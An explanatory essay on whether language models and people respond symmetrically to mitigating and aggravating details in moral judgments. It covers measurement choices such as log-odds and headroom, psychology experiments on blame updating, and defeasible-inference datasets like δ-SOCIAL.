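# Do language models respond symmetrically to mitigating and aggravating details?

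## What would it mean for a model to treat excuses and aggravating facts alike?

People now often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge behavior. Users describe a quarrel with a sister or a landlord and ask who was in the wrong, and companies use models to decide whether a request is safe to answer. These judgments depend on details, since one added sentence can make a shabby act understandable or a small lapse look cruel. A model would be too lenient if it responded only to excuses and too harsh if it responded only to damning facts.

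A model's response is symmetric if its verdict moves equally far for mitigating and aggravating details of equal strength. A mitigating detail is an added fact that makes an act less blameworthy or a request more acceptable, and an aggravating detail does the opposite. The verdict is the model's judgment, whether a study records it as a label, a rating or a probability. For example, a model might judge three versions of one act in separate conversations. In the bare case, a woman scrapes a parked car and drives off without leaving a note. The second version adds the mitigating detail that she was taking her son to hospital with a severe asthma attack. The third instead adds the aggravating detail that she first looked round to check that nobody had seen.

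To apply that definition, we need to specify what the verdict is about, how to measure "equally far", and what would make an asthma attack and a furtive glance equal in strength. Equal movement also may not always be the right response.

### Judging the act and blaming the person

In everyday speech the hospital trip is an excuse, but legal philosophers use the word more narrowly. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, John Gardner considers three replies to the accusation "Why did you hit him?", all of which admit the blow. If he was strangling me, I have a justification, because hitting him was the right thing to do, all things considered. If he had been winding me up all afternoon and I lost my temper, I have an excuse. I concede that the blow was not right but present it as an understandable human reaction. If a new medicine left me with no idea what I was doing,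 I deny responsibility, so there is nothing to justify or excuse. A criminal court must convict or acquit, but Gardner points out that outside the law justification and excuse come in degrees, which is why a graded verdict makes sense.

Under this scheme, the hospital trip is a justification, or at least an attempt at one. If the woman had driven off because she had just learned of her father's death, that would be an excuse in the strict sense. On the most familiar account, a justified person denies having done wrong and an excused person denies responsibility or culpability, but this distinction is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives counterexamples on both sides. Someone who harms an innocent bystander to prevent a greater harm may be justified and still wrong the bystander. Someone who shoots because a gunman threatens her life pleads that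 she responded to reasons as well as anyone could expect, which asserts her responsibility rather than denying it.

Aggravating details differ just as much in what they affect. Intent changes what the act was. A bad reason rules out the good reasons a charitable reader might have assumed. Repetition mostly affects how we judge the person and leaves the individual act unchanged.

The mixture matters because studies ask models different questions. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychological research, separates judgments of wrongness from judgments of blame. Wrongness applies to an intentional action, while blame applies to a person and covers accidents as well as deliberate acts. Blame also draws on more information: who caused the outcome, whether they meant to, what their reasons were, and whether they could and should have prevented it. Unjustified reasons make the judgment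 harsher, and justified ones soften it. In Malle's example, a father does wrong if he hurts his daughter, but not if he hurts her while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

Different details should therefore affect different judgments. A justification should lower both wrongness and blame, while a strict excuse should lower blame but leave wrongness roughly unchanged. So if a study asks only "Was this wrong?" and supplies excuses such as a lost temper, a model that keeps the same verdict is making a defensible distinction, and researchers would misread it as harsh. A similar problem arises with repetition, an aggravating detail, because a third offence is not obviously a worse act than the first, although the offender may deserve more blame.

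It is less certain how sharply people draw these lines in practice. Malle describes an experiment on a trolley dilemma, in which switching a runaway train saves many people and lets one die. Of the people asked beforehand, 65% called switching permissible, so about 35% of those asked afterward would be expected to call it morally wrong, but 49% did. Yet other studies in the same review found nearly identical ratings for "wrong", "blameworthy" and "forbidden". Malle suspects that their designs blurred the difference, because they asked about completed acts and used rating scales throughout.

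The wording of a question also affects whether the answer can show a small change in judgment. In a billion-word corpus of American English, Malle found "bad" in graded phrases ("how bad", "pretty bad") 216 times as often as in all-or-nothing ones. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. A question about permissibility invites a yes-or-no answer, which may stay the same when a detail shifts the judgment only slightly.

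### Four measures, four answers

Suppose the verdict is the probability that a model calls the act wrong. Researchers get this probability by asking the model for it, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often it calls the act wrong. The probability is p₀ in the bare case, pₐ with the aggravating detail and pₘ with the mitigating one. Researchers commonly use four measures of how far a detail moves this probability.

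Raw change is pₐ − p₀ for the aggravating detail and p₀ − pₘ for the mitigating one. It works equally well for ratings, where the unit is a point on the scale.

Share of headroom is the raw change in a verdict divided by its headroom, which is how far the verdict can still move in that direction before it reaches the end of its scale. Headroom is 1 − p₀ upwards and p₀ downwards, so the two quantities to compare are (pₐ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) and (p₀ − pₘ) / p₀. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) applied this correction to models' risk estimates for hospital patients.

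The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. The aggravating change in log-odds is ln[pₐ / (1 − pₐ)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)], and the mitigating change is ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] − ln[pₘ / (1 − pₘ)]. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) uses change in log-odds to compare pushes towards opposite options.

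Flip rate is the share of cases in which an added detail changes the verdict's category, such as from "wrong" to "not wrong". It excludes shifts within a category.

Suppose a model gives the bare case a 0.80 probability of "wrong." The glance over the shoulder raises that probability to 0.90, and the asthma attack lowers it to 0.60. The model calls the act wrong whenever the probability is above 0.50.

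| Measure | Aggravating detail (0.80 to 0.90) | Mitigating detail (0.80 to 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Share of headroom | 0.10 / 0.20 = 50% | 0.20 / 0.80 = 25% |
| Change in log-odds | 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 | 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 |
| Flip | no | no |

The model looks lenient on raw change, because the excuse moves its answer twice as far as the aggravating fact does. It looks harsh when each change is measured as a share of the available headroom, because the aggravating fact then has twice the effect. On log-odds the two effects are close, with the excuse slightly ahead, and recording only the labels would show no effect from either detail. A claim about asymmetry therefore means almost nothing unless it names its measure.

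The best argument for log-odds comes from the theory of evidence. In Bayes' theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies it to trials, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two rival hypotheses, so it measures the strength of the evidence separately from prior belief. The entry's example is a blood match that would occur by chance in 5% of unconnected people, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 20. If the prior probability that the defendant left the blood is 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, and if the prior is 50%, the match raises it to about 95%. The probability rises by 16 points in the first case and 45 in the second, but the change in log-odds is identical, because multiplying the odds by 20 always adds the same amount to their logarithm.

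Equal and opposite changes in the odds provide a benchmark for the other measures. If an ideally even-handed judge starts at 0.80, an aggravating detail that multiplies the odds by 2.25 moves the judge to 0.90, and a mitigating detail that divides them by 2.25 moves the judge to 0.64. The raw changes are 0.10 and 0.16, which looks like a lean towards the excuse. As shares of headroom, the distance available in each direction, the changes are 50% and 20%, which looks like a strong lean towards aggravation. Both leans are products of the arithmetic, since the judge is even-handed. By this standard, headroom correction replaces the distortion in raw change near the end of a scale with a larger one in the opposite direction.

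Log-odds also have weaknesses. Bayes' theorem is only an analogy here, because "wrong" is not a hidden fact like the source of a bloodstain, and how often a model answers "wrong" need not be a degree of belief. A seven-point rating has no odds unless someone rescales it. Log-odds are also unstable near the ends of the scale. If a model replies "wrong" eight times out of eight, the odds are infinite. Blandfort and colleagues avoid this by adding half a reply to each side of the count, but one stray answer can still count for nearly three times as much at the end of the scale as in the middle. Going from seven "wrong" replies to eight adds 1.22 to the log-odds, while going from four to five adds only 0.45. For probabilities, log-odds still seem the soundest choice, provided that a study also reports the raw figures so readers can see where the verdicts began.

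### What a fair test needs

The choice of measure hardly matters if the bare case starts near the middle. From 0.50, the even-handed judge moves to 0.69 or 0.31, which is an equal movement in both directions by raw change, share of headroom or log-odds. Such cases are hard to find, because a description of a theft or a betrayal usually starts close to "wrong" before anyone adds mitigating or aggravating details.

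If a model can only answer "wrong" or "not wrong", a case that starts at "wrong" can flip only to "not wrong", so its flip rate can't register aggravating details. A fair comparison of flip rates needs cases that start with each verdict, or a scale with more steps. Starting verdicts matter even on a richer scale. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Across all their edits to the posts, verdicts that began as "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. An apparent asymmetry could therefore come entirely from the mix of starting verdicts in the test cases.

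Researchers should also add both details to the same base case. If they add excuses to stories about broken promises and aggravating facts to stories about theft, they can't tell whether a difference in the model's responses comes from the details or the stories. Some studies test only context that pushes in one direction. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), added context made most models some 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. This shows that context matters, but not whether context favoring the rule would have shifted the models' choices as much.

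Making the two details equally strong is the hardest condition to meet. One approach is to reverse only one element of a sentence, but even carefully written pairs can differ in strength. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva illustrate one of their pairs with one narrator who reports that "most people" say they overreacted and another who reports that "everyone" says they did the right thing. "Everyone" is a stronger claim than "most people", and a less believable one.

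The strength of a detail also depends on what the text already implies without it. In a random sample of 100 uses of the phrase "morally wrong", Malle found only one that referred to an arguably unintentional act. Readers told that the woman "drove off" will presume that she knew about the scrape. They learn almost nothing if the text adds that she knew, but the opposite detail, that she never felt it, overturns their assumption.

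Criminal procedure has a comparable default. The prosecution has to prove every element of an offence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has to prove that the accused was not acting under duress unless there is some evidence of duress. If a model likewise assumes there is no excuse when none is mentioned, an excuse will give it more new information than a confirmation of guilt will.

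Researchers can ask people to rate the strength of each detail, then pair mitigating and aggravating details with equal scores. This is sensible, but it tests whether models respond as people do, so it cannot reveal a bias that people and models share. Calibrating the details on the model itself would be worse, because the test would then find symmetry by construction. The best details to use are probably those that can be counted or measured, such as the number of previous offences or the size of a loss, though few moral excuses can be quantified this way.

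The last requirement is a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its verdict when it judges the same text again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every unedited post three times, took the most common verdict as the reference, and set aside 40 posts on which the three runs gave three different answers. GPT-4.1 disagreed with itself on 3.9% of posts and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4%. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, no more than repetition did. If excuses flipped 10% of a model's verdicts, the effect would exceed the noise floor for GPT-4.1 but not for DeepSeek V3. The floor is lower for choice rates averaged over many trials, between 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points in the re-runs by Blandfort and colleagues.

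Random variation can also look like asymmetry. A verdict at 0.97 has almost no room to rise, so random variation tends to lower it, and an irrelevant sentence can look like a weak excuse. To account for this, researchers can add an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same case and measure the effect of each detail against that version. They then need to compare the two effects directly, because finding a significant effect for excuses and a non-significant one for aggravating facts does not show that the effects differ.

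### When unequal movement is the right response

A study could meet all these conditions and still find that verdicts move further in one direction. That isn't necessarily a fault. Blandfort and colleagues call asymmetry "not inherently bad", and two considerations, credibility and the consequences of mistakes, could justify it.

People lie in their own favour more readily than against themselves, and American evidence law relies on this. Courts generally exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said, but they make an exception for statements that damage the speaker's own interests. Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Williamson v. United States*, O'Connor (1994) traced the exception to the common-sense notion that reasonable people tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. She described self-exculpatory statements as the ones people are "most likely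 to make even when they are false". In that case, police had stopped Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine, and he confessed to carrying it but named another man as its owner. O'Connor held that only the parts of a confession that really hurt the speaker gain credibility from this reasoning, and noted that other parts of Harris's first account had turned out to be false.

Likelihood ratios show how large the difference can be. Suppose nine in ten drivers with a sick child would mention the child, and three in ten drivers without one would invent one. The excuse then multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. If one in five drivers who checked for witnesses would admit it, and one in a hundred who did not check would say they had, the admission multiplies the odds by 20. A reader would therefore be right to give the admission more weight. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva propose something similar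 for their models, which seemed to treat self-criticism as honest disclosure and self-justification as suspect.

The argument has two limits. Ginsburg, in a separate opinion that three other justices joined, thought even Harris's admissions were unreliable, because the police had caught him red-handed, so he had little to lose by confessing, and confessing let him present himself as a minor participant. An admission deserves credit only to the extent that it hurts the person making it. The second limit matters more for experiments on models: the argument applies only when the speaker has a stake in the outcome. If a neutral narrator states as a fact of the story that the boy was having an asthma attack, there is no self-interested speaker to distrust, and discounting the excuse needs some other justification.

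Costs provide a different kind of reason. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimise expected "justice costs", and that this fixes how confident a judge must be before finding someone guilty. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020) defines the criminal standard of proof in a similar spirit, as the one that minimises the expected social cost of false convictions and false acquittals together. The basic calculation takes two lines. Let C be the cost of condemning an innocent person, A the cost of acquitting a guilty one, and p the probability of guilt. Condemning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and acquitting one of p × A, so condemning is the cheaper course only when p exceeds C / (C + A). If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. (Such a threshold does not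 guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. That also depends on how many of the accused are guilty and how well the evidence tells them apart.)

Moving the threshold changes which details flip a verdict, even when the model's probabilities stay the same. In the example of the woman and the parked car, the probabilities were 0.80 for the bare case, 0.90 with the aggravating detail and 0.60 with the excuse. At a threshold of 0.85, the model doesn't condemn the bare case, so only the aggravating detail flips the verdict. At 0.70 it does, so only the excuse flips it. A model that screens requests may well need a low threshold instead, because helping a poisoner is worse than turning away a chemistry student. If it is nine times worse, the model should answer "unsafe" whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.10, and a slightly suspicious detail can rightly outweigh a fairly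 good reason.

However, the harm a mistake would cause is relevant only to the choice of threshold, and not to how far evidence should move a probability. It therefore can't justify a model's reported probabilities moving further for aggravating details than for mitigating ones of equal strength. A difference in credibility could justify this if the mitigating details come from the accused. To test that explanation, one can attribute the same details to a neutral narrator and check whether the difference disappears.

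## Do people treat the two alike?

Language models learn from what people write, so if people weigh mitigating and aggravating details unequally, models could too. Psychologists disagree about whether people do. Some hold that people blame first and look for reasons afterwards, so aggravating details should raise blame a lot and mitigating details should lower it only a little. Others hold that people follow the evidence, so both kinds of detail should change blame by about the same amount. Both sides cite experiments, but few of these add both kinds of detail to the same story.

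### Blame first or evidence first

*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) sets out the best-known theory of motivated blame. It holds that observers weigh the same things a court would, including whether the person acted freely, whether the act caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw the result. But they also react immediately to the harm and to the people involved. If that reaction is negative, they try to justify it, which Alicke calls blame validation. They demand less evidence, exaggerate how damning the evidence is, or search for more. Blame becomes the default, and adjustments for mitigating circumstances are "often insufficient".

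Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, suggest that people might work this way because assuming that others mean harm is usually safer than assuming they mean well. In one supporting experiment they list, participants judged a driver to be more of a cause of an accident when speeding home to hide cocaine than when speeding home to hide an anniversary present. In another, a journalist named Joan slips a sedative into a friend's drink before a job interview, and the friend falls ill from an allergy Joan didn't know about. Participants blamed Joan more for the illness, and saw it as more intentional, if she wanted to ruin the interview than if she wanted to help.

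These results show that dislike can influence judgments of cause and intent. But none of the listed experiments compares an excuse with an equally strong aggravating fact in the same case. Some of the extra blame may be reasonable, since drugging a friend to sabotage her is worse than drugging her to calm her nerves, whatever the outcome.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, begin instead with what blaming costs. Blame can do real damage, so communities expect a critic to have grounds for it. People can call an act wrong without saying why, but they can't acceptably blame someone and then decline to give a reason. The Path Model of Blame describes how people arrive at those grounds:

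1. The observer notices an event that breaks a norm.
2. The observer asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame.
3. The observer asks whether the person acted intentionally.
4. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons. Self-defense lowers blame, while a selfish or vengeful motive raises it.
5. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented the event and could have done so. Blame requires both.

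The case of the woman who scraped a parked car shows both branches. Because the scrape was an accident, the observer asks whether she should and could have avoided it. She drove off deliberately, so the observer also asks why, and the hospital trip is a possible reason. People don't have to go through every step, because one fact can settle several questions at once. News of a school shooting, for example, leaves no doubt about cause, intent or justification.

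This sequence specifies which facts matter but not how far each should move a verdict, so it doesn't imply that people treat mitigating and aggravating details alike. That prediction comes from the demand that people give grounds for their judgments. Someone who may have to defend a judgment in public has a reason to take excuses as seriously as offenses.

### Monroe and Malle's six experiments

Monroe and Malle (2019) tested the two predictions against each other in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame*. Participants read a bare description of an offense, such as Ted hitting a man with his car, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much blame the person who did it deserved. They then learned one more fact and could move the slider. The fact was one of six kinds: the act was intentional or accidental, the person had a bad reason or a good one, or the person could or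 could not have prevented it.

Study 1 produced these average changes for intent and reasons:

| New information | Change in blame |
|---|---|
| The act was intentional | +21.3 |
| The act was an accident | −19.2 |
| The person had a bad reason | +25.0 |
| The person had a good reason | −25.9 |

The increase and decrease in blame differ by about two points for intent and one point for reasons, with the increase larger in one case and the decrease larger in the other. If people blamed first and excused reluctantly, the increases should have been clearly larger. Studies 1 to 4 found symmetric updating among students, internet participants and members of the local community.

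People could still move equally far in both directions but stop short each time because they cling to their first judgment. To check this, Monroe and Malle had other participants read the offense and the extra fact together and give a single rating. The updated ratings showed no sign of clinging when compared with these single ratings. The comparison is weaker evidence about how people weigh excuses in general, because people who hear the whole story at once may also reduce blame too little for an accident, and both groups would then give the same overly harsh rating.

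Study 5 tested updating under cognitive load, with a second task competing for participants' attention. Alicke and colleagues hold that people blame automatically but need more effort to consider mitigation, so distracted people should have more trouble with excuses than with damning facts. Participants still updated symmetrically. This is probably the hardest of the six experiments for motivated-blame theories to explain, although the result may not hold for every task. *Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), includes cognitive load and time pressure among the conditions that change how much weight people give intentions and other mental states in moral judgment.

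In Study 6, the offenders belonged to an outgroup, a social group other than the participants' own, and participants did show bias. Monroe and Malle attribute this to weaker social pressure to justify blaming an outsider. But motivated blame explains the result just as well, because outsiders may provoke a stronger negative reaction to begin with. Study 6 therefore shows that people are not always even-handed, but it doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

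Supporters of motivated blame could accept the first five studies. Alicke and colleagues concede that when an event provokes no positive or negative reaction, the evidence determines how much people blame. A one-line story about a stranger named Ted may not provoke much of a reaction. But supporters could explain away any symmetric result this way, unless researchers measure how strongly participants react and show that the asymmetry grows with the reaction.

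In a later thesis, *Need For Cognition And Need For Closure*, Taylor (2022) used the same six kinds of information to test whether people update more if they enjoy effortful thinking or have less desire for quick, firm answers. Neither trait predicted overall updating when the new information concerned good and bad reasons or preventability, though there were some interactions when it concerned intent. Taylor concluded that people update their blame, which supports part of Monroe and Malle's account. But the thesis's predictions were about who updates most, not whether blame falls as easily as it rises.

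### Does equal movement show even-handedness?

A follow-up by Monroe and Malle suggests that the two details in each pair were not equally strong. When people considered the new information in isolation, they found the aggravating facts more compelling than the mitigating ones. If the weaker mitigating facts still moved blame by the same amount, people were giving them more weight relative to their strength. On this reading, Study 1 shows a lean towards mercy, the opposite of what Alicke predicted.

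The same pattern could also appear if participants had little room left on the scale to assign more blame. Average blame in the intent condition rose by 21.3, so it must have started at 78.7 or lower. Individual participants may well have started higher, though, so this limit might explain some of the apparent mercy.

Correcting for headroom can reverse the conclusion. If average blame had started at 65 for both versions of the intent question, learning of intent would have used up 61% of the available room, and learning of an accident only 30%. The two shares would be equal at a starting point of about 47, and above that the corrected effect is larger for aggravation. The strength of the facts and the limits of the scale therefore affect the interpretation in opposite ways, and we can't tell from equal raw changes which matters more.

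It's also unclear what people mean when they call a fact compelling. Malle and colleagues note that negative events attract more attention than positive or neutral ones. If that attention inflated the ratings, the aggravating facts may not have been better evidence than the mitigating ones.

Expectations matter too. Before learning whether Ted meant to hit the man, a reader has to guess. Suppose the reader's initial blame is an average of the blame each possibility deserves, weighted by how likely each seems. If q is the reader's probability that the act was intentional, consistency requires:

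q × (rise after learning of intent) = (1 − q) × (fall after learning of an accident)

With a rise of 21.3 and a fall of 19.2, q is 19.2 / 40.5, or about 0.47. The Study 1 averages are therefore what we'd expect from consistent readers who thought intent and accident about equally likely. A reader who assumed that nine in ten such collisions were accidents should move nine times as far on learning of intent as on learning of an accident, and would look very harsh despite being fair.

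This is a simplified model, and the averages cover more stories than Ted's. But if participants mostly assumed the offenses were accidents, equal movement would again mean they leaned towards mercy.

### Judging the person over several acts

Research on moral impressions of people has more often found a bias toward harshness. *Reframing of Moral Dilemmas Reveals an Unexpected “Positivity Bias”* (Kim, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which participants learn about several unrelated acts by the same person. Bad behavior after good typically changes the impression more than good behavior after bad. In one study, learning that someone had mutilated a small animal damaged a good impression more than learning that someone had donated a kidney repaired a bad one.

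Giving more weight to cruelty than to charity need not be a bias. Good and bad people both give to charity, but few good people torture animals, so cruelty is stronger evidence about character. In the terms of the previous section, it has a higher likelihood ratio.

In these experiments, however, people learn about a new act, whereas most excuses explain an act they already know about. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants learned that a man had broken into his neighbors' houses and removed "precious things", and then that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children. This reversed their negative impression of him, while learning about an unrelated act, his rescue of a baby from train tracks, only softened it.

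For their own experiments, Kim and colleagues wrote 24 stories whose details could be revealed in either order. In one, a fishing captain decides against new nets that would kill fewer dolphins. Some participants first learned that paying for the nets would force him to lay off crew members, while others first learned that he sold dolphin fins on the black market. They rated him or his actions from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (completely moral), then learned of the other motive and rated again, so both groups finished with the same facts.

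In Study 1, with 122 adults, ratings rose from 2.71 to 3.95 when the good motive came second, and fell from 4.01 to 3.34 when the selfish motive came second. Kim and colleagues call this difference a positivity bias. It appeared again in a preregistered replication with 549 adults, with an average rise of 1.38 and an average fall of 0.97. Results were much the same whether the questions were about the wrongness of the act or the person's character.

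The starting points were unequal, though, and some participants saw an irrelevant fact in place of the second motive. That fact raised the lower starting rating by 0.24 and the higher one by 0.06. The Study 1 averages allow a rough correction for both problems:

| Measure | Good motive second | Selfish motive second |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Change relative to irrelevant information | 1.00 | 0.73 |
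| That change as a share of headroom | 23% | 24% |
| That change in log-odds, with ratings rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The nearly twofold gap shrinks once we account for the irrelevant facts. It disappears when measured as a share of headroom, but on log-odds the good motive still has about 1.4 times the effect of the bad one. Log-odds seems the better measure, given how headroom correction changed the even-handed judge's results in the previous section, although a morality rating is not a probability. People probably lean somewhat towards mercy in these stories, but less than the raw ratings suggest.

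Even that may be a sensible response to the content, because the good motive may be the stronger detail. A captain who wants to protect his crew and also profits from dolphin fins has one decent reason for his choice. Learning about the crew gives a reason for a choice that had seemed purely selfish, but learning about the profit doesn't take that reason away.

Study 3 compared the effect of new facts about an old act with that of a new act. In one condition, participants again learned a second motive for the same decision, and their judgments changed more when the second motive was good (1.09 points) than when it was bad (0.79). In the other, they read a second, unrelated story about the same person, and their judgments changed more when that story was bad (1.25) than when it was good (1.01). The difference in the unrelated condition alone was too uncertain to establish a negativity bias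 (p = 0.09), but the reversal between conditions was statistically clear (p = 0.001).

Learning that an act was accidental, coerced or done for a good reason changes how people interpret that act, whereas learning that it was repeated tells them about other acts. If researchers use the first kind of detail as mitigating and past offenses as aggravating, they may conclude that people are harsh when people are actually responding differently to new acts than to new explanations.

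Kim and colleagues suggest that good motives are persuasive because they point to outside pressures on the person. Participants saw more external causes in good motives, but this accounted for only about 9% of the effect of direction when the facts concerned one act. The same pattern appeared with unrelated acts, so it cannot explain why the asymmetry reversed.

The order of the facts also mattered. Alicke argues that mitigating information works better early, before a bad impression has formed. But in Kim and colleagues' first study, participants gave the same facts a kinder final rating when the good motive came last (3.95) than when it came earlier (3.34). The situations differ, since Alicke's example concerns emotional stress before a car accident, but researchers can't assume that order has no effect.

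All these experiments also tell participants the excuse, whereas in ordinary life people have to notice it themselves. Isserow argues in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* that people are rather bad at noticing circumstances that partly excuse others, such as a looming deadline or trouble at home. Someone could therefore weigh every excuse they hear fairly and still blame others too much, because they never hear about most of them.

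## What do defeasible inference datasets show, and how far can they be trusted?

Testing models the way psychologists have tested people requires many examples of acts with both mitigating and aggravating details. Datasets of defeasible inference come closest to providing them. A defeasible inference is a conclusion that is reasonable given what we know now but that new facts can weaken or overturn. If Tweety is a bird, we can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Moral rules often work the same way. Lying to a friend is wrong, but perhaps not if the lie saves the friend's life.

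The datasets contain hundreds of thousands of facts that strengthen or weaken a conclusion, and recent models can usually tell which effect a fact has. This is limited evidence that models respond symmetrically, because a model can recognize that a fact weakens a conclusion and still not change its answer. The best-known dataset also has to be relabeled to separate excuses from aggravating facts.

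### Where the added facts come from

*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced δ-NLI, a dataset that much later work extends or reuses. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each item in δ-NLI has a conclusion, usually a premise, and an added sentence, which is called a strengthener if it makes a reader find the conclusion more likely and a weakener if it makes the conclusion seem less likely.

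The conclusions in δ-NLI come from three older datasets. SNLI pairs image captions with statements that may or may not be true of the picture. ATOMIC links everyday events to their likely causes and effects. Social Chemistry 101 contains 292,000 short statements of social norms. Rudinger and colleagues used about 10,000 of these norms to make δ-SOCIAL, the part of δ-NLI most relevant to moral judgment.

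For each norm in δ-SOCIAL, five crowdworkers each wrote a strengthener and a weakener. They did this by thinking of a situation in which the norm holds "especially if" something is true, and another in which it holds "unless" something is true. For the norm "You should help your family with funeral expenses," a strengthener is "They have asked you to chip in" and a weakener is "You are not financially stable to help out." Workers could not simply negate the norm, but they could mark it as impossible to update. Other workers then rated the sentences on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". The dataset has 49,364 strengtheners and 46,434 weakeners for 9,854 norms.

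Researchers can use this material for two tasks. In classification, a model receives a norm and an added sentence and labels the sentence a strengthener or a weakener. In generation, the model receives the norm and a label and writes a sentence to match, which people then judge. Generation is harder because the model has to produce an exception instead of recognizing one.

*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used language models to write contexts on a larger scale. Setting a fire, for instance, is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. The dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, has about 578,000 contexts for 115,000 everyday actions. Its headline total of 1.2 million entries also counts the explanations that accompany the contexts.

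In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to ask for the detail that would most change a moral judgment. Crowdworkers wrote about 33,000 questions for it, and the language model GPT-3 generated roughly 80,000 more by inferring what question each sentence in δ-SOCIAL might answer. For 53% of situations, at least one of GPT-3's questions had both a strengthening and a weakening answer. For example, one question about the norm that your kids should be your number one priority was how old they are. The answer "toddlers" strengthens the norm, and "adults" weakens it. Such pairs are especially useful for testing symmetry because both details concern the same feature of the situation.

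For *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave workers a behavior and a setting, and asked what circumstances would make the behavior expected, okay or unexpected. The 155,000 resulting norms include many contrasts, such as a customer who drinks coffee in a café and a barista who drinks it while working there. A behavior that starts at "okay" can shift toward either expected or unexpected, while δ-NLI doesn't guarantee that shifts in both directions are possible. But "unexpected" covers improbable acts as well as forbidden ones, so an unexpected act isn't necessarily blameworthy. Independent raters also judged only 55% of the situations they checked to be correct.

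One of NormBank's examples shows a limit of adding facts one at a time. A waiter may drink soda, and people may drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink it while working. An experiment that adds each fact separately would find no effect, even though the two together make the act worse.

### Relabeling strengtheners and weakeners

A strengthener supports a conclusion and a weakener undermines it, whether the conclusion approves or disapproves of the act. The fact that a lie protected someone weakens "It is wrong to lie" and excuses the liar, but the fact that the liar was after money weakens "It is okay to lie" and makes the act worse. Anyone who treats all the weakeners in δ-SOCIAL as excuses will therefore mix excuses with aggravating facts.

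We can classify each detail as mitigating or aggravating by multiplying two signs. Let a be +1 if the conclusion approves of the act and −1 if it condemns it. Let u be +1 for a strengthener and −1 for a weakener. The detail is mitigating if a × u is +1 and aggravating if it is −1.

"Should" norms need an extra step, because the act that might deserve blame is usually the failure to do what the norm recommends. Nobody needs an excuse for paying toward a funeral. The norm condemns *not* helping, so a is −1. Here is how the rule applies to four examples:

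| Conclusion | Added sentence | Label | Act to judge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is rude to point out their weight problem | You are a nutritionist | Weakener | Pointing it out | Mitigating |
| It's okay to cancel a job interview | You are too lazy to get out of bed | Weakener | Canceling | Aggravating |
| You should help with funeral expenses | You are not financially stable to help out | Weakener | Not helping | Mitigating |
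| You should help with funeral expenses | They have asked you to chip in | Strengthener | Not helping | Aggravating |

In δ-Rules-of-Thumb, a strengthening context makes the *action* more acceptable, so it can excuse the action. For example, the dataset describes "flaking out on someone" as rude, and Rao and colleagues give a strengthening context in which the other person has been behaving in a way that harms themselves or others. To convert this to the δ-NLI format, we write the conclusion as "It is rude to flake out on someone", so a is −1. The person's harmful behavior makes that conclusion less convincing, so the context becomes a weakener and u is also −1. The product is +1, which correctly classifies the detail as mitigating. The weakening context, in which a close friend is having a hard time and needs support, becomes a strengthener, so the product is −1 and the detail is aggravating.

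The same sentence therefore gets opposite labels in the two datasets whenever the norm condemns the act. Merging them without relabeling could cancel out a real asymmetry.

Relabeling has limits, because some details don't fit either category well. δ-Rules-of-Thumb also includes the norm that it is nice to lend your mother your car. Lending it is kinder if she needs it for a job interview, but this detail removes no blame because there was none. If the verdict was already "acceptable", the change won't show unless the scale also measures praise. The fact that someone's children are adults weakens the duty to put them first, rather than excusing a failure to meet it. To test excuses properly, researchers should choose norms that already attach some blame to the act, and leave out details that only change whether the norm applies.

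### What separate scores reveal

Few of the published results distinguish the two labels. Rudinger and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify the sentences in δ-SOCIAL. Its combined score was 86.2%, close to the human score of 87.6%, but they don't report classification scores for each label. The main classification results for NormBank are also combined, with a best accuracy of 75.4% across its three categories.

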